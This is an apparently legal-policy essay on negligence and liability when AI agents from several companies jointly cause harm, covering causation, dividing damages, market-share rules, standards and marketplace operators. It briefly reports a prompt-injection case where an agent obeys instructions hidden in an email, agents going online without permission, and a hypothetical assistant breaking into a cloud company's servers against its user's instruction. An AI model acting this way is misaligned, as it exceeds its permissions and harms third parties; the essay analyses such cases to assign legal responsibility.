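The analogy fits someone who uses an AI system as their own weapon much better than it fits an attacker who hijacks somebody else's agent. If a purchasing agent obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email, the developer is more like a hotel that gives a room key to anyone who asks. Hotels check who is asking in order to keep thieves out, so the hotel cannot plead that a thief was unexpected. Wrongdoing does not normally excuse a defendant who omitted a precaution meant to prevent it. The researcher who planted rules in an editable document that the test agent Ash trusted exploited a weakness of this sort. A developer who sold a similar agent after the experiment was published would have trouble claiming that such an attack was unexpected.

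The taskforce takes a stricter view when an AI system acts on its own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that developers, deployers or both are "highly likely" to be liable for the resulting harm unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" describe the harm broadly, so they would help the bakery. But the taskforce also thinks that makers of general-purpose models are usually less exposed than makers of narrowly targeted applications. In the flour case, the claim would therefore be stronger against the company that built the purchasing agent than against the company that trained the model inside it.

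The statement does not bind any court, but it may well influence English judges. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that they have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The statement also addresses victims who could have limited their own losses. If an employee of the second chain had seen an alert at midnight and ignored it, an English court could reduce the chain's damages but could not refuse them altogether on that ground.

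### Warnings and hindsight

Jurors are supposed to judge a developer by what it knew, or should have known, when it acted. Published failures and official warnings add to that knowledge. A developer in 2009 could have said with some justification that nobody had seen trading programs bring down a market in minutes. But the risk management framework that NIST published in 2023 lists an AI system's "interactions with other AI systems" as a source of risk, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the passage. A developer cannot easily claim now that this whole category of risk was unknown.

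A developer's own test results are stronger evidence, because they show what it knew, not just what it could have read. This also gives developers a reason not to test. Even with such results, there is room to argue about how specifically a developer must have foreseen the harm. OpenAI's early warnings, for example, showed agents exchanging messages and getting online without permission, but not hundreds of agents attacking another company. The Hugging Face attack could therefore have been both unprecedented, as OpenAI says, and foreseeable, as California alleges.

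Developers can fairly reply that everything looks foreseeable afterwards. Researchers have described so many ways for agents to fail together that almost any accident will match a description in some paper. A lawyer can read that description to the jury, who will not hear about the hundreds of predictions that never came true. Abungu cites the Utah Supreme Court's decision in *Jeffs v. West* (2012) in support of judging defendants without hindsight, but an instruction to ignore the outcome is hard to follow when the outcome is the reason for the trial.

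Dated records help a jury more than instructions do. The jury can compare what the developer's test reports, security alerts and reading material contained before the accident with what the developer did in response. Hand's formula also gives a careful company some protection against vague warnings, since a warning that gives no idea of probability justifies little more than cheap precautions, such as a cap on flour orders.

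## Who pays when agents from several companies cause one harm?

Suppose a building contractor uses an orchestrating agent to plan its work. To prepare for a trench, the agent asks another company's mapping agent where the underground pipes run. It passes the answer to a digging agent, built by yet another company, that controls the digger. The digger breaks a water main, and the flood ruins $9 million of machinery in the factory next door.

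All three developers were careless. The planning company let its orchestrating agent accept maps without checking their age. The mapping company let its agent present a two-year-old plan as current. The digging company let its agent start work without using the machine's pipe detector.

The factory lost property, so the rule against claims for purely economic loss does not apply, and a broken pipe is an obvious danger of digging. If the factory can prove these facts, it will probably win against all three companies. How much it receives depends on whether the companies can pay and which state's law applies. If it cannot prove which agent went wrong, it may receive nothing.

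### Several causes of one flood

Courts usually test factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. A current map, an age check or a scan would each have saved the water main, so each company's carelessness was a factual cause of the flood. The victim does not have to identify a single cause, and a long chain of agents does not by itself rule out factual cause.

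The but-for test goes wrong when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two diggers, controlled by agents from different developers, break the main in two places at the same moment, and either break would have flooded the factory. The flood would have happened without the first developer's mistake, and also without the second's. On a strict but-for test, neither developer caused it, so the factory has a weaker claim than if only one had been careless.

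American courts avoid this result by asking whether each fault was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court quoted this rule from the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law. The rule allows a jury to hold a careless defendant responsible even if another force, which involved no misconduct, was enough to cause the harm by itself. A careless developer therefore could not escape liability by pointing out that someone else's agent would have caused the same flood through nobody's fault.

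In English law, the principle of "material contribution" can make a party liable even if its contribution was too small to cause the harm alone. For example, suppose agents at three building sites each carelessly pump 600 litres of water a second into a drain that can carry 1,000. One site's water would not make the drain overflow, but the 1,200 litres from any two would, so the overflow would have happened even if one of the three had pumped nothing. All three sites could still be liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, reports that the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why this rule should not apply to AI.

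The barrister Mandagere (2026) points out in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the material contribution rule applies only if the damage would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined actions. If heavy rain would have made the drain overflow anyway, the rule does not help the victim.

Failed safeguards are harder to judge. Suppose the mapping agent should have warned that its plan was old but didn't, and the digging company had set its own agent to ignore such warnings. Neither company could have prevented the flood by correcting only its own mistake. A court could treat this like the two broken pipes, since either mistake alone was enough to make the warning fail, but lawyers have long disagreed about such cases. Such cases could become common among agents, because many precautions need one agent to raise an alarm and another to act on it.

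### When an agent chooses its own partners

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that AI liability law still assumes a single agent with an identifiable developer. When an orchestrating agent picks specialists from other companies as it works, no person has chosen that combination. She thinks this makes it difficult to apply the rules on component parts, employers' liability and joint wrongdoers.

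In product liability, the maker of a part generally pays if the part was defective. It can also be liable if it played a substantial role in fitting the part into a product and the fit made the product defective. Srinivasan objects that this doctrine assumes that somebody specified the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the planning company had "assembled" a product out of agents it had never heard of.

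This difficulty is real but fairly narrow. An outdated map is defective no matter who requests it, so a claim against the mapping company does not depend on who assembled the agents. Courts have also begun to apply the doctrine to AI. In *Garcia*, the judge let the mother pursue a claim that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI, though she alleged a long partnership between the two companies, whereas here software chose the partner in seconds. The doctrine fits worst when every agent works as intended and only the combination is dangerous. Even then, the factory could sue the planning company in negligence for letting its agent choose partners carelessly, without having to show that anyone had assembled a product.

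Her objection about employers' liability (*respondeat superior*) states the rule too strictly. She writes that the doctrine requires someone to have authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's. But employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, including many that the employer had forbidden. The more basic obstacle is that an AI agent is not a person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its employer would be liable. Mandagere reports that the UK taskforce takes this view of English law. The doctrine is therefore unavailable even when only one agent is involved.

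Victims lose less from this than it might seem, because each company is still liable for its own carelessness and that of its human staff. English law also imposes some duties that the holder cannot delegate. According to Mandagere, a hospital trust could not avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). The patient would have one obvious defendant, however many agents had handled the scan. The factory has no such relationship with any of the companies, but one of them might owe this kind of duty to a driver who fell into the trench, because it covers dangerous work on public roads.

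Srinivasan also says that AB 316, which bars defendants in California from blaming an AI's autonomy, does not specify which of several companies loses that defence. On a natural reading, all three lose it, but the statute has no rule for dividing the damages among them.

Her strongest point is about joint wrongdoers. She argues that without a record of each handoff, a plaintiff faces a "near-impossible" task in showing which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. Her claim about dividing fault seems too pessimistic, since juries often divide blame on rough evidence. In *Summers*, the California Supreme Court noted earlier decisions that let a jury make the best division it could, because wrongdoers are in no position to complain about uncertainty. But the factory first has to prove that the mapping company was careless at all, which could well be impossible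 if nobody kept the map or the request for it.

### Dividing a $9 million loss

Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for the flood to the planning company, 30% to the mapping company and 10% to the digging company. The planning company is insolvent and pays nothing. How much the factory recovers depends on whether the state limits each company's liability to its own share or applies joint and several liability.

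| | Liability limited to each share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning company (60%, insolvent) | $0 | $0 |
| Mapping company (30%) | $2.7 million | $6.75 million |
| Digging company (10%) | $0.9 million | $2.25 million |
| Factory recovers | $3.6 million | $9 million |
| Factory bears | $5.4 million | $0 |

Joint and several liability lets the factory collect the whole $9 million from either solvent company. The mapping company was three times as much at fault as the digging company, so in the end it bears three-quarters of the loss. If the factory collects everything from the digging company, the digging company has to recover $6.75 million from the mapping company and risks finding that the mapping company cannot pay either.

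These percentages apply only to damage that a court cannot trace to one wrongdoer. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses a 2023 accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software mistook the crash for a side collision, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. If doctors could tell which injuries she had suffered before the robotaxi reached her, Cruise would not normally have to pay for those. The flood did all its damage at once, so nobody can divide the damage that way.

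There is a good argument for joint liability in the flood case. The digging company bears only 10% of the fault, but a scan would have prevented the entire loss. If the planning company is insolvent, it seems fairer for the careless digging company to bear the unpaid share than for the factory, which did nothing wrong.

Many American states have nevertheless limited joint and several liability, mostly since the 1980s. Critics of the rule often cite *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), about a collision on a miniature-car track. The jury found the victim's fiancé 85% at fault, the victim 14% and Disney 1%. Florida's highest court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of the damages. Critics said the rule encouraged plaintiffs to look for a rich defendant with a slight connection to an accident. Businesses and local governments also blamed it for a sharp rise in insurance premiums, though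 how much it contributed was disputed.

The old rule of joint liability had also lost part of its justification. Courts used to deny any compensation to a victim who was even slightly careless, so joint liability protected only blameless victims. Most states now reduce a careless victim's damages instead. Once a jury has assigned everyone a percentage of fault, including the victim, it is harder to justify making a defendant pay more than its own share.

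States set different limits on joint liability. In 1986, California voters kept it for economic damages, such as repair costs, and ended it for losses such as pain and suffering, so the factory could still collect its $9 million there. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible. Only the insolvent company meets this test in the flood case, so the factory would recover $3.6 million.

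Under limits like the one in Texas, a large developer can reduce its share of the fault by leaving the riskiest step in a chain of agents to an agent from a small company with few assets. If that company goes bankrupt after an accident, the victim bears its share. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an orchestrating agent that looks for the cheapest partner may often pick a company that has spent little on safety and has little money to pay for mistakes.

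### When no record shows which agent failed

So far the factory has known what each agent did. Suppose instead that the orchestrating agent consulted two mapping agents from different companies, both companies carelessly supplied outdated plans, and no record shows whose plan the digger followed. The factory can prove that each company was careless, but there is only an even chance that a given company's plan caused the flood, and negligence law normally requires more than that.

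*Summers v. Tice* dealt with the same problem. Two quail hunters fired carelessly in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet came from one of their two guns, but nobody could tell which. The California Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, and the court left them to divide it between themselves.

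One of the court's reasons was that defendants usually have better access to the evidence. This reason fits software companies well, though it was doubtful for hunters using identical ammunition. While the factory's owner can see only the water, each mapping company can examine its own servers and models.

The rule is narrow. The victim must prove that both defendants were careless, so the rule does not help if one of the two maps was accurate. FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* adds that the victim must show that no third person could have caused the injury. If the orchestrating agent might have consulted any of twenty mapping agents, suing two of them is not enough. Courts later built on *Summers* to create market-share liability, which divides a loss among the makers of similar products.

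The California Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Spangard*, decided four years before *Summers*, went further in one respect. A patient had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with an injured shoulder. He could not say who had hurt him or how, but the court let him proceed against everyone who had been in charge of him and left it to them to explain the injury. A business harmed while its data passes through five companies' agents overnight is similarly unable to say which agent caused the harm or how.

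But a court might hesitate to extend *Ybarra* that far. A shoulder injury is not a normal risk of appendix surgery, so it suggested that someone had been careless. The doctors and nurses were also caring for the same patient and could reasonably be expected to know what had happened. Companies whose agents interacted for half a second may know no more about each other than the victim does.

When a defendant's own breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove, an English court may also judge the victim's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would consider this where a developer should have recorded an agent's inputs and did not. That gives companies a reason to keep handoff logs, which reasonable care probably requires already. But this approach works only against the company that should have kept the records, and in a chain of agents that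 may not be the company whose agent failed.

When science cannot identify the cause, the House of Lords' decision in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) might help claimants. Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused their cancer. The court held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. Mills & Reeve reports that the taskforce thinks this approach could extend to AI. That would be a significant step, because English courts have mostly limited *Fairchild* to cancer caused by asbestos.

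Experiments may make some of these exceptions unnecessary. The taskforce suggests that experts could rerun an AI system with different prompts to see how it reached its output. If the digging agent ignored the pipe detector in 900 of 1,000 repeat runs, a court would have good evidence of a general fault. A rare error would be harder to reproduce. Every company would also need to have kept the version of its agent that was running that day, because running one agent without the others might not reproduce the failure.

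Srinivasan suggests that legislators could settle the matter in advance, for example by presuming that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. In the flood case, that developer is the planning company. It decided how its agent picks partners and what the agent tells them, so it has some influence over every later step. The presumption would give the factory an obvious company to sue and the planning company a reason to avoid partners whose agents keep no records or cannot prove their identity, since it would need that evidence to defend itself.

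Pinsent Masons reports a similar view from the UK taskforce, that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But the taskforce was not proposing a special rule for orchestrating agents.

The presumption could be harsh on the developer of an orchestrating agent that worked properly, because the developer would have to prove a fault in another company's system that it may have no right to inspect. Some chains also have no clear orchestrator, because a specialist agent can delegate work to other specialists. Srinivasan does not say whether her presumption would cover carelessness, causation or both. If it covered only causation, the factory would still have to prove that the planning company had been careless.

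In the flood case, the factory would also have to rely on the presumption against the planning company, the only insolvent defendant. A legislature that adopted the presumption would therefore need to preserve joint liability or require developers to carry insurance.

Mukherjee and Chang propose organising the evidence in such cases in a diagram they call an Operational Agency Graph. It has a point for every person, company and AI agent involved, and an arrow wherever one influenced another. The court would label each arrow with what happened, such as a design choice or a user's instruction, and rate its importance as heavy, moderate or light. It would then follow the arrows back to the people and companies behind the agents.

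These weights depend on three features of an agent. Its goals stand in for intent, its ability to predict harm for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care. In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches "ScraperBots" that copy copyrighted material. The arrow from the developer is heavy if the developer's documents show that it put speed ahead of legality, CreatorBot had logged warnings of infringement, and CreatorBot's only safeguard was a crude list of blocked websites. The arrow from an ordinary user is light, but it is heavy if the user told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions.

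A diagram like this could help a jury follow the flood case, but it would do little to divide the loss, because somebody would still have to turn "heavy" and "moderate" into 60% and 30%. The CreatorBot example names only one developer, so it does not test the method on a dispute between companies. In the robotaxi case, Mukherjee and Chang treat Cruise and its software as the key points on the graph, although a court dividing the woman's losses would also have to consider the driver who hit her first.

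A graph cannot make up for missing evidence either. The CreatorBot analysis assumes the plaintiff has already obtained the developer's design documents, test reports and logs. Without a record of which map the digger followed, nobody knows where to draw the arrow in the graph.

### Developer, deployer and user

Each agent in a chain may have several companies behind it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than twenty people, mostly lawyers, to consider how these companies should share responsibility, and summarised their discussions in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The paper's list of possible defendants includes companies that train models, provide tools, run platforms for building agents and build the finished agents. If a different company filled each of the four roles for each of three agents, the factory would face twelve possible defendants,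 as well as the contractor that deployed the agents and the site manager who gave the instructions.

The group first considered what each party controls. A model developer shapes a model's basic behaviour but often does not know how customers will use it. A deployer knows the task and its dangers but can do little to change the model. Some members therefore thought that model developers should deal with general risks, such as made-up answers, and leave the risks of a particular use to deployers. Others replied that model developers have the most control and should do more.

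To test these ideas, the group imagined a user called Alice, who asks her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The agent needs a document she stores with a cloud company, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the company's servers, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data to identity thieves. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. Its written reasoning shows that it considered asking her, but she was asleep and the class was filling up.

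The model's developer might be at fault for training it to follow instructions too loosely or for failing to disclose that tendency. The company that sold the assistant might have tested it too little. The company that provided the browser tool has a better defence, because its tool correctly carried out the clicks the agent chose. IMDA's group asked whether the tool should still have blocked some of the agent's actions, and thought the answer might depend on how the agent broke in.

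Alice is the least promising defendant. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and doubted that such a person should have to watch an assistant all night. She also has a defense on causation. If the written reasoning is accurate, the agent had correctly identified what she wanted and went ahead anyway, so a better instruction probably wouldn't have prevented the harm, and a claim based on her wording would fail the but-for test. But the group warned that an agent's account of its reasoning can be wrong. A court should be wary of a company that relies on such an account to blame its customer.

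The cloud company could lose part of its compensation if its own security was poor. The group assumed that the company had met industry standards, but asked whether businesses should now take special precautions against agents. That question will matter more as agents routinely access companies' systems. A company whose systems are easy to break into may find it harder to recover its whole loss from the developer of the agent that broke in.

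In Singapore, the factory would also have to show that the defendant had a sufficiently close connection to it, which lawyers call proximity. Most American states would not require this. The group was unsure that the assistant's seller was close enough to the cloud company or to its other customers, because finding a duty on that basis could imply a duty to the whole world.

The group had members from OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as universities and law firms. Most thought that existing law could deal with many cases in which several companies' agents cause one harm, but they disagreed about proof. Some thought courts had managed similar problems before, while others thought agents were much harder to investigate than earlier technology. Suggestions for helping victims included compulsory record-keeping, legal presumptions and a quicker forum for consumer disputes. The paper recommends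 no particular policy.

One idea from IMDA's group is to compensate the victim before deciding who was to blame. The law could require one company, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the victim, to pay first and then recover the money from the others. The group discussed this as a form of strict liability and expected that choosing the company would be difficult. In the factory example, the machinery would be replaced before the companies argued about old maps and unused detectors.

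### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can also agree in advance who will bear a loss. Freshfields reports the UK taskforce's view that contracts will generally be the main way to allocate liability within an AI supply chain. A common method is an indemnity, a promise to reimburse someone for certain losses. Because the factory signed nothing, such promises cannot reduce what the companies owe it, but they can change which company finally bears the loss.

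Suppose the contractor agreed to indemnify the digging company for any damage the digger did. Under joint and several liability, the digging company would otherwise bear $2.25 million of the loss, but it can now recover that amount from the contractor, even if the contractor did nothing wrong. An indemnity from the planning company would be worth little or nothing, because that company is insolvent.

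Contracts work less well when an orchestrating agent picks its partners during a task. The companies have no time to negotiate and may have no contract, or only standard terms that one agent accepted automatically. If the mapping company's terms limit its liability to the price of the map, they might prevent the planning company from recovering more, but they would not normally bind the digging company, which never agreed to them.

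Deals between programs can be binding even when the result is absurd. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), which IMDA's paper discusses, the operator of a cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update security credentials and lost access to market prices. A customer's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. The operator tried to cancel the trades, claiming they were a mistake. Singapore's highest court refused to excuse the operator, because the customer's programmer had not known of any such mistake when writing the program. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an obvious error.

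The trading program in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so it made some sense to ask what its programmer had known, but a modern agent may make a deal that no programmer imagined. Until a court decides such a case, a company cannot be sure it can undo a bad deal its agent makes with someone else's agent.

A large business can negotiate protections. A company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week, for example, could insist on a right to cancel them within that week. Consumers usually have to accept the terms they are given, and Alice's terms made her responsible for everything her assistant did. The group feared that if every company in a chain used such terms, users would end up bearing most of the risk. Singapore, like Britain, has laws limiting unfair disclaimers, but the group did not settle how far a developer should be able to rely on a general warning that agents sometimes behave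 unexpectedly.

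## Can the duty reach harm when every developer took reasonable care?

Negligence law mostly cannot reach such harm, because a company that took reasonable care has not breached its duty, even if its agents and other companies' agents together injured thousands of people. Courts also tend to judge each company's precautions separately, although some precautions work only in combination. Courts seldom ask whether a company should have deployed fewer agents. The most promising remedies apply to the places where agents interact, because whoever runs such a place can make decisions that no single developer can.

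Lawyers have barely started on this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal architecture for AI agents, leaves it to the common law to deal with harm that agents' collective behaviour causes to strangers. It notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left open how contracts between companies should interact with negligence when several agents are involved.

### Safeguards that work only in pairs

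Suppose a pharmacy chain and a medicines wholesaler use agents from different developers. Patients sometimes get the wrong medicine because of mistakes in the orders between the agents, and the expected cost of the injuries is $2 million a year. Each developer could add a checking system for $0.6 million a year. One system alone would catch some of the mistakes on its own side and cut the yearly injury costs by $0.4 million. If both developers added one, the agents could compare what one sent with what the other received, and the reduction would rise to $1.6 million.

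| Developers with the system | Yearly cost of systems | Expected injuries | Total | Who is careless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | Nobody |
| One | $0.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.2 million | The developer without it |
| Both | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | Nobody |

When neither developer has the system, a court that applies Hand's formula asks how much harm one of them would have prevented by adding it. The system would have cost $0.6 million and prevented only $0.4 million of harm, so neither developer was careless and the patients recover nothing. Once one developer has the system, the other could prevent a further $1.2 million of harm by spending $0.6 million, and is careless if it does not.

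Everyone together would be better off by $0.4 million a year if both developers installed the system. But if they start without it, negligence law gives neither a reason to install it first, because the first to do so would spend $0.6 million to prevent injuries it did not have to pay for.

*Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, describes the opposite problem, in which companies take too much care. Two factories beside a lake can each buy a filter for 6, and pollution from either one is enough to cause harm of 10. Two filters cost 12, so society is better off without them. But if one factory installs a filter, the other has to do the same or pay for the whole harm, so both can end up installing one. The article suggests making it easier for companies in this position to coordinate.

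Talking to each other would not help the patients. The two developers pay nothing if neither installs the system and $0.6 million each if both do, so they might well agree to leave it out. Pressure to install it has to come from someone else, but may not need to be strong. A developer that left the system out while the other had it would face about $1.2 million a year in liability for the injuries the system could have prevented. Installing it therefore has the lower expected cost if a developer thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. A demand from one large customer could be enough to make a developer think that.

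A patient's lawyer might also argue that each developer should have taken the precaution of sending the other a proposal. An email costs almost nothing and could have led to savings of $0.4 million a year. This argument is reasonable when two companies deal with each other every day, but much weaker when an orchestrating agent picks a new partner for every task. Even in the first case, the developer could reply that the other would have refused.

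Courts could avoid the problem by judging each developer's care against what the other developer ideally should have done. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) distinguishes this test from one that judges a party's care against what the other party actually did. If a court assumed that the wholesaler's developer had installed the system, it would find the pharmacy's developer careless for not having it, and vice versa. Both would then be liable when neither had installed it.

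Economic models of negligence usually assume that courts judge care in this second way. Feldman and Kim argue that Hand did not judge it this way, because he expected the barge's owner to allow for the tug crews' likely haste. The ideal comparison also requires much more evidence, because the patient would have to prove what two systems would have achieved together when the developers had built neither.

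Judging care by what the other party did can also excuse a company that should have acted. In Feldman and Kim's example, an injurer could spend $60 to remove an expected loss of $100, while the victim could spend $40 to halve it. If the victim has already spent the $40, the injurer doesn't have to spend $60 to prevent the remaining $50 loss. The total cost is then $90, instead of the $60 it would have been if only the injurer had acted. Similarly, if a company builds an expensive filter for other agents' mistakes, the developers of those agents may no longer have a duty to fix them.

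### Too many careful agents

Even if every company takes the right precautions, some risk remains, and it grows with the number of agents. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why negligence law does little about this. A driver who takes due care does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so negligence law does not discourage driving on a whim. If careful taxi drivers do not pay for injured pedestrians, fares leave out the cost of those injuries, and people take too many taxis. The price of an AI agent can leave out harm to strangers in the same way.

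Economists call the precautions a person takes when doing something "care" and how much they do it "activity". This distinction matters especially in an open population. In a market where thousands of investors use similar trading agents, each agent might sell when prices fall sharply to protect its owner's savings. Each might also have a spending limit and an owner who can switch it off. But after a sharp fall, the agents would all sell at once and push prices down further.

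Assume that such crashes cost other investors an expected $10 million a year when 1,000 agents are trading, and that doubling the number of agents quadruples the loss, because each agent's sales can trigger all the others. Each agent earns its owner $30,000 a year. Adding one more agent increases the expected loss by about $20,000 when there are 1,000 agents, so it does more good than harm, but by about $40,000 when there are 2,000, so it does more harm than good. The best number is 1,500, but owners will keep adding agents as long as each new one earns them money. At 3,000 agents, the expected loss is $90 million a year, which equals everything the agents earn.

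The assumption that the agents behave alike is plausible. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that many financial institutions already rely on the same suppliers of AI models and data, and that agents may make markets react faster.

Small owners also escape some duties of care. A $5 million monitoring system that halved the $90 million loss would save the market far more than it cost, but no court would expect an owner to pay for it if their only agent adds $60,000 to the expected loss. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that companies may even deliberately keep an activity small so that its risk stays below the cost of a worthwhile precaution.

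Scholars disagree about how sharply negligence law separates the care taken in an activity from the decision to do it at all. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can do nothing about harmful behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite the remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites the English case of *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court similarly held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

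Ramakrishnan adds that jurors receive broad instructions on reasonable care that do not mention the economists' distinction. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, goes further and argues that "activity" is a name for whatever precautions the negligence test leaves out. On that view, the number of agents would count as care once courts were willing to examine it.

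Ramakrishnan's argument is convincing for a developer that releases one dangerous model, because a court has to judge only one decision by one company. It does not work for the 3,000 investors. A court would have to decide how many agents the market could bear, and then which owners should have stayed out, even though their agents were identical. A developer that had sold the same agent to all 3,000 would be a better defendant, because it chose how many to sell and could have tested how copies of its agent behave together. Even then, the other investors' losses would be purely economic, so most American courts would probably reject a negligence claim.

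### Market shares

When victims could not tell which of many companies had hurt them, the Supreme Court of California divided liability by market share. The leading case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a malignant tumour, which she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later nobody could tell which company's pills her mother had taken.

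The rule in *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two hunters, did not help her, because the company responsible might not have been among the handful she had sued. By four votes to three, the court let her proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial percentage" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even if it had probably played no part in the injury.

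The majority answered that the payments would roughly even out. If 1,000 women sue, a company that made 10% of the pills pays a tenth of each woman's damages, when it should have paid the full damages of about 100 women. The totals are similar only because every company used the same formula and every pill was equally dangerous.

Some agents are more dangerous than others. Suppose one developer supplies 80% of the agents in a market, and its agents make one harmful mistake per million tasks. Another developer supplies the remaining 20%, and its agents make nine per million. If all the agents do the same amount of work, the second developer causes about 69% of the harm but pays for only 20% of it when damages are split by market share. The first developer also gains little from making its agents safer, because its share of the damages depends on its sales.

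Courts could apply the rule to agents only if they had reliable failure rates for adjusting each company's share, or if they limited it to nearly identical agents. The closest match to DES would be a case in which many companies ran unmodified copies of one freely available model and nobody could tell whose copy had done the damage. Even then, the copies would probably have different instructions and permissions.

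Market-share liability also addresses a different problem from the one the trading agents raise. In *Sindell*, one of many allegedly careless companies had caused the injury, and the court thought that careless companies, rather than an innocent plaintiff, should bear the cost. In the crash, the exchange's records show who sold, every agent contributed, and no owner was careless. Ramakrishnan observes that courts often relax the proof of causation because there is strong evidence of negligence, which is missing here.

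### Shared standards as the measure of care

A technical standard requiring every ordering agent to have the checking system could solve the pharmacy problem. Each developer would expect the other to comply, and a court could treat a missing system as carelessness without repeating the calculation.

Economic theory gives this idea some support. Kundu and Pal (2020), in *On the Choice of Liability Rules*, review proofs that no rule for dividing losses always leads to the best result if negligence means failing to take a precaution worth its cost. Some rules do if negligence means falling below a level of care set in advance to minimise total cost. Courts tend to use the first definition, which is easier for them because the parties find the evidence and the judge acts as a referee. A standards body could calculate the level of care that the second definition requires, which a court cannot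 do. These proofs concern one injurer and one victim, so they apply only by analogy to two developers and a patient.

Courts differ in how much weight they give a standard. Under England's *Bolam* test, a professional who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of professionals is not negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a future NIST standard could become such a practice. In an ordinary negligence case, an American jury could disregard the standard, as it could any other industry custom. A legislature could make the outcome more predictable by establishing a presumption that a developer who fails to meet the standard was careless.

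The standard would also have to cover communication between agents, since two checking systems that cannot read each other's messages are no better than one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of published designs for AI trading agents, mentions some candidates, including identifiers for agents, activity logs, and a way for an agent to prove who authorised it. The last of these builds on the login technology websites already use.

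An industry that writes its own safety standard may set it too low. *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a blasting-cap case discussed in the *Sindell* opinion, gives companies some reason not to. Thirteen children injured in twelve explosions sued six manufacturers that made up almost the whole American industry. None of the companies had put warnings on individual caps. The federal court reasoned that the companies could be jointly responsible for the risk because they had followed the same safety standard and left some of the safety work to their trade association. If the children showed that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that it was not responsible.

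The court in *Hall* thought this approach might suit an industry of five or ten producers but not one with countless small ones. It would therefore fit the few companies that train the leading AI models better than the thousands that build agents on them. The approach could also discourage developers from cooperating. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California held that companies do not commit a joint wrong merely by relying on each other's testing and copying each other's methods, so developers that copy each other's weak precautions may be safer from lawsuits than those that meet to agree on better ones.

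### Duties for whoever runs the meeting place

If the pharmacy and the wholesaler traded through an online marketplace, its operator could admit only agents with the checking system. That requirement would reduce the total cost, before enforcement, from $2 million to $1.6 million. If the operator could enforce it for less than $0.4 million a year, not imposing it would fail Hand's formula. A court that recognised a duty of care on the operator could find it careless even though neither developer was.

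An operator can also control the number of agents. The exchange in the trading example could charge each agent a yearly fee of $20 multiplied by the number of agents in the market. At 1,500 agents, each would pay $30,000 a year, and adding another would not be profitable.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that such powers matter because no single organisation can reach the whole system once agents from several organisations share an environment. It recommends compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give people and other agents time to respond, and monitoring of the whole population of agents, with "circuit breakers" that slow or pause it.

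*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes what might trip a circuit breaker, such as a sudden increase in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking over a resource. The first response might be to charge the fastest agents more or limit their requests, and the last would be to pause all non-essential activity until someone identified the problem. Nobody can set the thresholds sensibly without data from real agent markets. A court would have trouble saying that a reasonable operator would have stopped at 10,000 transactions a minute when another operator chose 50,000.

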